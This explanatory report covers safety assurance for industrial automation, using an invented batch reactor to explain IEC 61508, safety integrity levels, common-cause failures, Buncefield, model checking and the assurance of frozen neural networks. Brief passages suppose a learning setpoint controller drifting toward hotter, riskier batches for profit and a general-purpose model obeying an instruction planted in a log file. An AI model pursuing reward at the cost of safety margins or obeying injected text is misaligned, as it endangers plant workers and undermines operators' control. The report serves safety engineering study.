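# Safety assurance of fixed-function and learning components in industrial automation

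## What are fixed-function, trained and learning components?

Industrial automation uses machines to run factories and process plants without a person acting at each step. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and positions, controllers compute a response, and valves, heaters and motors carry it out. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a plant will injure people or damage its surroundings no more often than society will tolerate. The discipline grew up around components whose behaviour an engineer had specified in advance, such as a switch that cuts off a heater at a set temperature. Plants now also contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers are also trying out controllers that keep adjusting themselves while they run, and general-purpose AI models like those behind chatbots.

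The term "AI" does little to distinguish the newer components from older ones. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with eight other government agencies, counts any system as AI if it uses machine and human inputs to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. This definition covers ladder logic, the relay-style programming that has run factory equipment for decades, and some of the shutdown systems that protect chemical plants. It does not capture the differences that matter for safety, which are easier to see in a particular plant.

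### A reactor with five components

In this invented plant, a company makes a chemical in batches in a heated, stirred vessel. Operators fill the vessel, heat it to about 60 °C, hold it there for some hours while the reaction runs, then cool and empty it. The reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, so a batch that overheats can keep heating itself until the pressure bursts the vessel.

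The last automatic defence is a hard-wired high-temperature trip. A temperature switch with its own sensor opens a relay at 75 °C, which cuts the heater's power and opens an emergency cooling valve. It contains no software and stays tripped until a person resets it.

Day-to-day temperature control belongs to a feedback controller of the commonest industrial type, proportional-integral-derivative or PID. It compares the measured temperature with a target, the setpoint, and computes the heater's output from the difference, which engineers call the error:

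output = *K*p × error + *K*i × (accumulated past error) + *K*d × (rate of change of error)

The three *K*s are fixed numbers that an engineer chooses when tuning the loop. The proportional term responds to the current error. A controller with only this term tends to settle slightly off target. On a cold day, for example, it can supply the extra heat needed only while some error remains. The integral term corrects this because it keeps growing until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot.

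*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) publishes the settings of such a loop for a simulated chemical plant. Suppose the reactor is 2 °C too cold. The proportional term immediately raises the heater output by 0.06, from its normal 0.61 to 0.67. The integral term adds a little over 0.008 each minute, so if the error persists it adds another 0.06 in about seven minutes. The controller has no derivative term, which is common. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), installers in heating and ventilation normally leave the derivative out, and people still call the loop "PID". *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) cites a 2002 US survey that found PID controllers in 97% of regulatory loops in petrochemicals, power and manufacturing.

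The reactor's third component is a neural network that estimates how much product the vessel holds. A laboratory can measure the concentration from a sample, but that takes time. The network produces an estimate every minute from readings the plant already has, such as temperatures, pressure and the load on the stirrer. A neural network is in effect a long formula with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A program feeds in past sensor readings that have matching laboratory results, compares each estimate with the laboratory's figure, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this many times. The engineers then test the network on batches that were not used in training, freeze the parameters and install it.

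Nobody writes down the rule that connects the sensor readings to the concentration. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes such functions as driven more by data than by specification. This complicates safety assurance, where testing usually means checking a product against its specification.

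A fourth component chooses the temperature setpoint that the PID controller follows. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a set of correct answers. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward (here, say, the value of product made less the cost of steam) and adjusts its parameters so that actions with better results become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions from readings is called its policy. Training usually aims to increase a sum of rewards over time, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ and so on, where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. The program can therefore learn to prefer an action that lowers the immediate reward if it raises later rewards enough. A cautious company would do all the training in a simulator and then stop, but the controller in this example keeps learning from the real reactor. Its place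 in the hierarchy is ordinary. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) points out that most industrial optimising controllers already sit above PID loops in this way.

The fifth is a language-model agent that drafts recipes for new products and schedules maintenance. A language model is a very large neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, gives it tools such as access to the maintenance database, and carries out the actions it proposes. Language models are the best-known foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different jobs. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on foundation models. Three quarters described prototypes or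 early validation, and 9.1% offered evidence oriented towards deployment.

The simulated plant in *OperAItor* has much the same layers, though it runs continuously rather than in batches. PI loops regulate the process, and eleven separate interlocks protect it, one of which stops the heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 kelvin (75 °C). A language-model agent sits above both layers. It may move setpoints within limits and start standby pumps, but it cannot change a trip threshold or override a trip. Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty fault scenarios. Without the agent, 18 ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models they tried, and a check on each proposed action, between 5 and 8 did. The simulation paused while the model computed its answer, so the results reflect the quality of the decisions but not their speed.

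### Three questions, often run together

Terms such as "adaptive", "narrow", "autonomous" and "just a controller" tend to combine answers to several questions about a component. Three of those questions are easier to consider separately.

One distinction between components is whether their behaviour changes in service. Engineers write the input-output behaviour of a fixed-function component, such as the trip or the PID controller, and it changes only when people change it. A frozen component got its behaviour from data during development, and its parameters no longer change in use. A component that learns in service changes its own parameters using data from its operation. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes nearly the same distinction between static (offline) and dynamic (online) learning. The distinction depends on whether the component's rule for computing outputs changes, not on whether its internal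 state does. The PID controller's accumulated error changes constantly, so two identical temperature readings an hour apart can produce different heater outputs, but its rule for computing those outputs stays as the engineer wrote it.

Separately, components differ in the range of tasks they can perform. The concentration estimator performs only one. The model inside the maintenance agent could also translate a manual, write control code or summarise an email. These tasks count towards its range even if the plant bought it only for maintenance.

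Components also differ in whether they pursue outcomes, which is roughly what people mean by "agentic". Definitions vary considerably. The German engineering guideline VDI/VDE 2653, which Henkel and colleagues quote, defines a technical agent as any self-contained hardware or software with specified objectives in controlling a technical system. That definition arguably includes a PID loop. For now, we can roughly call a component agentic to the extent that it chooses its outputs for their effects.

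Small modifications to the reactor show that each answer can change while the other two stay the same. If the concentration estimator recalibrates itself every night against the day's laboratory results, it goes from frozen to learning in service, but its only job is still to match a number. Suppose instead that a general-purpose model replaces the estimator, reading the same sensor values as text and returning a concentration. Its parameters are still frozen and its task is still to match a number, but it could do a vastly wider range of things, including following an instruction that someone has inserted into a log file.

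The last question still distinguishes the reinforcement-learning controller from the estimator if the controller's learning is switched off after a year. Both are then frozen, narrow networks, but training favoured the controller's outputs for their effects in the reactor, such as more product for less steam, and the estimator's outputs for their agreement with laboratory results.

| Component | Does its behaviour change in service? | Range of tasks | Does it pursue outcomes? |
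|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature trip | No, fixed-function | One | No, in ordinary usage |
| PID temperature controller | No, fixed-function | One | Holds a temperature; depends on the definition |
| Concentration estimator | No, frozen | One | Apparently not |
| Setpoint controller | Yes, learns in service | Narrow | Yes, at least in the rough sense |
| Recipe and maintenance agent | Parameters frozen; its tools, notes and instructions change | General-purpose | Yes, in the rough sense |

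These questions are kept separate because each answer can undermine a different part of the evidence. If a component learns in service, last month's tests were run on a version that is no longer installed. If it is general-purpose, the tests may have covered only a small part of what it can do. If it pursues outcomes, it may find ways to reach them that no tester thought to try. A label such as "narrow AI" addresses only one of these concerns.

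### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, which reproduces text from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

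The basic standard is IEC 61508. The published edition dates from 2010; voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, still lists it as in development. The standard defines harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a reaction that can heat itself. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the vessel bursting. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event.

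An IEC overview (2022) gives a model example of a safety function: to prevent a vessel from rupturing, a certain valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. It specifies the event to prevent, the action, the threshold and the time allowed.

Rausand notes in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. In the reactor, for example, a reaction already under way still produces heat after the heater is switched off, so the vessel is safe only while cooling water flows.

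Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures (Egawa and Mariani, 2022, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*). A corroded contact in the trip's sensor is a fault, and a reading of 70 °C when the vessel is at 80 °C is an error. If the trip then does not act, that is a dangerous failure. If the trip shuts down a healthy batch, that is also a failure, but a safe one.

The standard sorts failures by cause. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay sticking or a sensor aging. A manufacturer can't predict when a particular relay will stick, but can estimate the failure rate from records of thousands of them. Systematic failures come from a mistake in specification, design, installation or later change, and they recur whenever the conditions for them recur. If an engineer set the trip at 75 °C when the reaction already runs away at 72 °C, the trip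 and every copy of it will fail at every runaway, and replacing the relay will not help. Early functional safety concentrated on random failures because safety functions were made of hardware. The use of software shifted the emphasis to systematic failures. A frozen neural network's errors are also systematic, because if its estimate is wrong for a certain combination of readings, it will normally be wrong in the same way each time those readings occur.

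### Safety integrity levels

A safety function must be more dependable the more risk it has to remove. IEC 61508 defines four bands of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each on two scales. SIL 4 is the most demanding.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure when called on | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
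|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand scale suits functions that rarely have to act. A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the 2010 definitions, under which low demand means no more than one demand a year. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. The IEC's pressure-vessel function has to reach SIL 2 with a factor of 150, so it may fail on at most one demand in 150. A vessel that would otherwise burst once in ten years would then burst about once in 1,500 years.

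That last figure depends on the rest of the plant as much as on the safety function. If demands arrive once a year instead of once every ten years, the same valve in the same condition allows about one rupture every 150 years. In the reactor, a setpoint controller that learns to run hotter batches because they are more profitable could bring the vessel up to 75 °C far more often than the trip's designers assumed. If demands came more than once a year, the trip would no longer count as a low-demand function, even though nobody had changed it.

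The hourly scale is for functions that act often or all the time. In continuous mode, the safety function continuously keeps the equipment safe, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else prevents it. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces as one example. There is no waiting period in which to find the fault, so the useful measure is how often dangerous failures happen. The upper limit of SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of running. The hourly figures are smaller than the per-demand ones by a factor of ten thousand, and ten thousand hours is a little more than a year.

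A SIL applies to a whole safety function, with sensor, logic and valve taken together, as the IEC overview stresses, although people in the trade often speak of a "SIL 2 sensor". Relay failure data can't show how often specifications contain mistakes, so the standard supplements the level's numerical target with methods of design, review and testing, and requires more of them as the level rises. Those methods depend on someone having written a specification and then built to it.

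### Safety cases

Standards set out what engineers should do, and a safety case is their structured argument, backed by evidence, that the resulting system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain first formally required a safety case in 1965, for nuclear power.

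For the reactor, the top claim might be that the vessel is acceptably safe for making this product, in this building, with this crew. The supporting argument would cover each hazard separately. For overheating, the claim would be that the trip acts in time and fails on fewer than one demand in 150. The evidence would include failure records for the relay and sensor, results of periodic tests, a review of the wiring, and a calculation of how fast the temperature climbs between 75 °C and the point of no return. The assumed number of demands would also need justification, so the argument would have to cover the setpoint controller even though the controller is not part of the trip.

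The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), accepts factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental evidence. It also calls for proof that the safety requirements are the right ones, and checking this is the natural way to catch a trip set at the wrong temperature. A safety case also needs an argument explaining why the evidence supports each claim. Feakins and colleagues fault one published safety case for an advanced AI system because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without such an argument.

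Their larger complaint is that many of the safety cases proposed for advanced AI models rest mainly on the finished model having passed its tests, whereas safety engineers start a safety case at the concept stage and maintain it until they scrap the equipment. They observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step in that process. For the trip, keeping the case current mostly means logging tests and repairs. This is harder for the setpoint controller, because every adjustment it makes to its own parameters is a design change that no engineer has reviewed. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the evidence for any continuously learning system weakens as its behaviour moves away from the behaviour that people tested.

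## How do fixed-function machines fail, and what evidence shows them safe?

Fixed-function machines can have both random hardware failures and systematic failures. For a device as simple as the reactor's high-temperature trip, engineers can calculate the risk of random failure in a few lines of arithmetic. Systematic failures have no comparable rate, and they cause much of the harm.

### How often would the trip fail?

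Suppose the trip's sensor, relay and cooling valve together suffer one dangerous failure per million hours, of a sort that nobody notices until a technician tests the trip or the reactor needs it. The plant tests it once a year, every 8,760 hours. Immediately after a successful test, the chance that the trip has failed is zero. The chance grows by about one in a million every hour and reaches 0.00876 just before the next test. A reaction could overheat at any point in the year, so the relevant figure is the average, which is half the maximum:

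average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate × interval / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

The risk reduction factor is about 228, which is within SIL 2 and enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 150 demands.

The same number is also the average fraction of time the trip is out of action, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. This averages about 38 hours a year, but in roughly 113 years out of 114 the trip would work all year. In the remaining year it would fail, and the failure would go undetected for six months on average.

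One failure per million hours is an optimistic assumption. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from the cross-industry 61508 Association, uses 2.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours for a shutdown valve and the parts that move it. At that rate, a single valve tested yearly would have an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0092, close to the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, even without counting the sensor.

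The formula also holds only if the failure rate is constant, the test finds every dangerous failure, and the technician leaves the equipment as good as new. Real tests miss some failures. In the Association's example, the valve test checks movement and timing but not internal leakage, which makes up 15% of valve failures. Allowing for imperfect tests of the valves, sensors and logic cuts the whole system's risk reduction factor from 717 to 295. If the yearly test of the reactor's trip finds 90% of failures, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the trip after ten years, the average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083.

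### Two trips instead of one

The company could install two complete trips, each able to protect the vessel on its own. If they failed independently, the average probability that both had failed would be (rate × interval)² / 3, or about 0.000026. Multiplying the two trips' average probabilities would give a divisor of 4, but the correct divisor is 3 because both probabilities peak at the same time of year, just before the test.

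Two similar trips in one plant do not fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several channels together because of something they share. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* gives the example of two pressure sensors on a single pipe connection, which solids can plug. A technician can also miscalibrate both sensors. In the reactor, both cooling valves might depend on the same water supply. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats such utilities as part of the safety function.

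The usual calculation assigns a fraction β of each channel's failures to common causes and assumes that these disable every channel:

average probability ≈ [(1 − β) × rate × interval]² / 3 + β × rate × interval / 2

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 0.000023 and common causes contribute 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024. Common causes account for nine-tenths of that total.

| Arrangement | Both or all fail independently | Common cause | Total | Band, on this number alone |
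|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | not applicable | not applicable | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| Two trips, β = 0 | 0.000026 | 0 | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| Two trips, β = 5% | 0.000023 | 0.000219 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| Two trips, β = 12% | 0.000020 | 0.000526 | 0.00055 | SIL 3 |
| Three trips, β = 5% | 0.0000001 | 0.000219 | 0.00022 | SIL 3 |

The second trip makes the protection 18 times better, but it would have made it 171 times better if the two trips were fully independent. A third identical trip adds almost nothing, so money is better spent on reducing what the trips share, for example by using a different type of sensor, a separate pipe connection or a different maintenance crew. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse equipment because it is more complex and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

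The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to know. IEC 61508 offers a checklist of 37 questions for choosing it, but Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. Field data suggest that engineers have assumed values that are too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where a 2013 industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, the recommended value rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the failure probability of the paired trips. Rates varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment.

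### Mistakes in specification, maintenance and use

A machine can injure someone without any part of it failing. SOE, a British society for operations engineers, describes a maintenance engineer who climbed into a machine that seemed to have stopped but was only pausing as part of its automatic cycle. Another engineer opened a guard gate whose interlock should have kept the machine off, but the interlock had failed and the machine restarted.

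HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examined 34 incidents involving control systems and traced each to the stage of the system's life where its primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown:

| Stage of the primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
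| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

By these figures, the primary cause of 65% of the incidents existed before the equipment entered service. Later changes were the primary cause of another 20%.

The sample is small and old. It cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the systems that ran without incident, and its categories do not separate worn-out hardware from human error. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) described plans for a successor with more incidents. The 2003 edition kept the 1995 analysis unchanged, and HSE maintains that its findings still hold. The percentages are best read as a rough guide to where to look. Even on that reading, calculations like those for the trip address a minority of the problem, because they assume the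 specification is correct.

### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a gauge for normal operation and an independent switch in case the gauge failed, which is the kind of protection engineers recommend. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major-hazard sites as the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck. The gauge had three alarms set at increasing levels, but all of them relied on its reading, so none could sound. An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it did not operate, and at 5:37 petrol started to spill from the roof. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which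 started a water pump, and the cloud exploded almost at once, probably from a spark at the pump. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next to the depot was nearly empty because it was early on a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lever could also move down, because the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low levels. On a high-level switch, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the device. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff seem to have thought it was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever stayed in the disabled position or was free to fall into it.

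The formula relies on the proof test to restore the equipment, but in this case the test disabled it. More frequent tests would not have helped. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the tank's original switch from the early 1980s had no test facility. Making the switch testable, normally an improvement, introduced a new way for it to fail. The Competent Authority concluded that the 2004 replacement should have gone through a formal management-of-change process, in which engineers assess a modification and identify the procedures it affects.

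The gauge had also stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and the site's defect log did not record the pattern. Meanwhile, the depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early years, and supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the high-level alarms because the depot was short of space. Any weakness in the last defence becomes more dangerous when that defence is needed more often, as it would be in the reactor if the setpoint controller learned to run hotter batches.

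### Checking written logic

Analyzing the switch's circuit would not have revealed the missing padlock. But engineers have unusually strong methods for finding mistakes in the logic itself, because the logic is written down and has a finite number of states.

A reviewer can compare the hard-wired trip's wiring diagram with the specification line by line, and a technician can then test every case. There are eight combinations, because the temperature is above or below 75 °C, the trip has latched or not, and the reset button is pressed or not. These tests cover all of the trip's logic, though the technician still has to check the threshold and the response time.

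Most industrial logic now runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Thirty on-off inputs have about a billion combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one per millisecond. Fifty inputs would take over 35,000 years. Programs whose output also depends on the order of earlier events would need even more tests.

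Model checking tests a program against its requirements without running each case separately. Engineers translate the program into a mathematical model and write each requirement as a formula, such as "the heater is never on while the trip is latched". Software then determines whether any reachable state or sequence of states violates the requirement. If one does, the software produces a counterexample, which lists the steps that lead to the violation. It can cover enormous numbers of states because it represents large sets of them with compact logical expressions.

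Finland's nuclear industry has used model checking since 2008. In *Model-checking I&C logics*, Pakonen (2021) reports 66 confirmed design issues across several reactor projects. A third involved equipment acting when it should not, which is hard to rule out with conventional testing. Exact timing, down to milliseconds, contributed to 30% of the issues, and wrong or badly timed operator actions were a primary cause in 27%. The potential consequences ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function.

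In a case that Pakonen describes in simplified form, an operator should have been able to switch a control setpoint from high to low once the temperature returned to normal. If the operator pressed reset before then, the logic cancelled the permission to switch and the setpoint stayed high. Few testers would think to try an early reset. The original model had 66 trillion reachable states, and the software took 5 to 15 seconds to check a requirement on a laptop processor.

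More recently, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, checked the complete safety program of the system that keeps people away from particle beams at GSI, a German accelerator centre. The program had too many configurations to test exhaustively. GSI wrote the requirements, one team at the physics laboratory CERN wrote the program, and a separate CERN team verified it. They corrected discrepancies and repeated the check until the program matched the formal requirements. The manufacturer hid the code of some proprietary building blocks, so the verifiers had to reconstruct them from documentation and simulations. The proof for those blocks therefore depends on how accurate the reconstructions are.

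Model checking also cannot always handle large programs, as happened with some functions in an earlier CERN project (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, 2022). Some tools search only a fixed number of program cycles, so they can find an error but cannot prove that none occurs later. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) distinguishes these from tools whose proofs cover any number of cycles.

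The larger limit of model checking is that a program can fully meet a requirement that is wrong. A trip set at the wrong temperature would pass the check if the specification contained the same mistake. Model checking can still help find such mistakes indirectly. In the earlier CERN project, some discrepancies turned out to be errors in the specification, and the counterexamples helped experts see what they had asked for.

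### Keeping the evidence valid

These results apply to one version of the program in one installation. Change control keeps them relevant by requiring anyone who alters the logic, a threshold or a test procedure to assess the effect and repeat the affected checks. This is feasible for a fixed-function component because the component does not change its own rule. Physical parts still age, so the plant also needs proof tests, followed by a check that the technician has restored everything. HSE's *Maintenance error* lists disconnected safety features and incorrect setpoints among the common maintenance failures.

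Past service can also count as evidence. Under IEC 61508, a component is "proven in use" only if it has a restricted, clearly specified function and documented experience with a specific configuration. The documents must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the integrity level claimed. Earlier conditions of use must closely resemble the new ones, or the engineers must analyse the differences. Users must have had an effective way to detect and report failures.

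Neither high sales nor a long period without complaints meets that standard, especially for equipment that rarely has to act. The Buncefield switch was on Tank 912 for 17 months, but counting that time as failure-free service would have been worthless because the switch was often disabled and nobody noticed. Even with good reporting, claiming higher reliability requires more failure-free experience.

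### The risks that remain

The hazards of fixed-function machines are mostly foreseeable. Everyone at Buncefield knew that an overfilled petrol tank could burn, and the Competent Authority said its investigation had identified no new lessons about preventing major accidents. It found management failings similar to Buncefield's in the 1998 gas explosion at Longford, Australia. However, the Buncefield explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was then known.

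Because systematic failures repeat, people can also correct them. After the Buncefield explosion, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, which removes the fault from every switch fitted with the pin. Such failures mostly come from human errors, often made long before the accident in a specification, a purchase order or a test procedure.

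## What changes when the function is learned from data and then frozen?

Freezing a network means that the version running in the plant is the version that passed the tests. It also makes the network's behaviour repeatable, including its errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls such a model deterministic, and the reactor's concentration estimator is deterministic in the same sense as its high-temperature trip.

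A frozen network can still look erratic. If its estimate is good on Monday and poor on Tuesday while the plant seems to be in the same state, an operator may suspect chance when in fact one reading differed slightly. Freezing a network also does not settle whether it plans ahead internally or whether EU machinery law treats it as self-evolving. Even the simplest frozen network is hard to assure because engineers have no complete specification to check it against.

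### A component without a specification

The trip's specification fits on one line, but a complete specification for the estimator would give the right concentration for every combination of sensor readings. A company that had one would not need the network. In Pai's notation, the network computes *f*, the true relation between readings and concentration is *g*, and the network is correct if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* in its operating domain. Usually nobody knows all of *g*, and the company knows it only where the laboratory has measured a sample.

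Engineers can still write partial requirements, such as a maximum error. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data and the error measure that training tries to reduce take the place of the rest of the specification. A reviewer therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour back to a written requirement.

In conventional safety software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that they can test it separately. They cannot deal with hazards one at a time in a learned component, because retraining can adjust every parameter. For example, if the estimator reads too high after cold starts and they retrain it with 200 additional cold-start batches, its estimates for ordinary batches may change too, so they have to repeat all their earlier tests.

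*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme situation, in which developers discover what a model can do only after training it and have no stable right answer to test against. That fits general-purpose models better than the estimator, which can be checked against laboratory results, though these arrive late and cover only a few samples.

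### How a frozen network goes wrong

How dangerous an error is depends on what the plant does with the estimate. Suppose operators use it to decide when a batch may leave the vessel. If the estimate is too high, they will pump half-reacted material into an uncooled storage tank, where it can keep heating itself.

One cause of such errors is a gap in the training data. Suppose the company has records of 3,000 batches, 12 of which ran with a partly blocked cooling jacket. Training reduces the average error, and those 12 batches add little to it, so the network may learn a rule that fits the other 2,988, and a good average score would hide the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes missing data from failed learning. A network may misread a traffic sign because few training images showed it, or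 because the network didn't learn that sign under the training settings that gave the best overall score. More images would help in the first case, but the second may need a different model or different settings.

Wrong labels in the data also make a model less accurate. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which three retinal specialists labelled medical data. The same model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from the specialists' adjudication instead of a majority vote. At the reactor, a technician might record the time each sample reached the laboratory instead of the time it left the vessel, twenty minutes earlier. The network would then learn to report the concentration of twenty minutes earlier, and it would pass any test that used records with the same mistake.

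A network can also be right when installed and become wrong later, without any change to its parameters. Engineers call the cause drift. Data drift is a change in how often different inputs occur. In a hot summer, the cooling water arrives warmer, and the estimator receives combinations of readings that were rare in training. Each combination still goes with the same concentration as before, but the network may have learned these combinations badly. Concept drift is a change in which output is correct for a given input. If the company switches to a catalyst that causes more side reactions, readings that used to go with 82% product may now go with 74%, and the network will still output 82%.

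Data drift is a change in *p*(*x*), the frequency of each input, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, stays the same. Concept drift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*). Sources differ on whether *p*(*x*) may also change during concept drift. Hodge and colleagues hold it fixed, whereas ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, although the inputs stay the same in its example. In that example, a model judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. Someone then speeds up the machine, and the old distance is no longer enough.

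Monitoring software that compares this month's readings with the training data can detect the warm cooling water, but if the readings look ordinary, only fresh laboratory samples will reveal the new catalyst. A change of recipe can make a fixed-function component out of date too. However, a reviewer can compare the trip's single threshold with the new chemistry, whereas no one can look up which of the network's parameters depended on the old catalyst.

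Some errors come from input changes too small to notice. Over a small range, a network's output changes roughly in proportion to each input, so many tiny changes can add up if they all move the output in the same direction. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 on the output. Shifting every number by one brightness step (1/255 of the full range) in whichever direction raises the output will raise it by 3,072 × 0.05 / 255, or about 0.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the output by about 0.01.

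This is why networks that tolerate ordinary noise can still fail on deliberately altered inputs, called adversarial examples. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, noise or a hardware fault can occasionally have a similar effect, and attackers without access to the data have succeeded by putting stickers on an object. Training on adversarial examples is one defence, but some published defences have failed in later tests. The estimator is less exposed than a network that uses camera images to detect people near a robot. It has perhaps a dozen inputs, which leaves less room for tiny changes to add up, and an attacker would have to reach the sensor signals.

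Some networks report a confidence with each answer, but it can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the camera network sorts images into "empty", "pallet" and "person". It computes a score for each, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total, so the three shares add up to 100% and nothing is left for "none of these". Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give "empty" 67%. A person under a reflective sheet, which the training images never showed, might produce scores of 10, 5 and 0, which give "empty" 99.3%.

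### AMLAS, stage by stage

Safety engineers cannot check the finished network against a complete specification, so they also base their argument on how it was built. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises that argument into six stages. The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

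Scoping, the first stage, starts from the hazards of the whole plant and works out how the trained component could contribute to them. For the estimator, the resulting requirement might be that it must not lead operators to release a batch before the reaction is 90% complete. This requirement doesn't mention neural networks or error rates. It can be less strict if another check, such as a laboratory sample before every release, would catch a mistake. Hawkins and colleagues warn that human checks have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer.

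In the requirements stage, the team turns this into measurable requirements. A performance requirement might be that the estimator reads no more than 3 percentage points too high whenever the true figure is below 90%. A robustness requirement might be that this holds for any cooling-water temperature from 5 °C to 25 °C, and with any one sensor wrong by 1 °C. The direction of the error matters because a high estimate can cause an accident, while a low one wastes time. Average error, the usual measure in machine learning, does not distinguish between the two. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a plant that meets them and check whether it stays safe.

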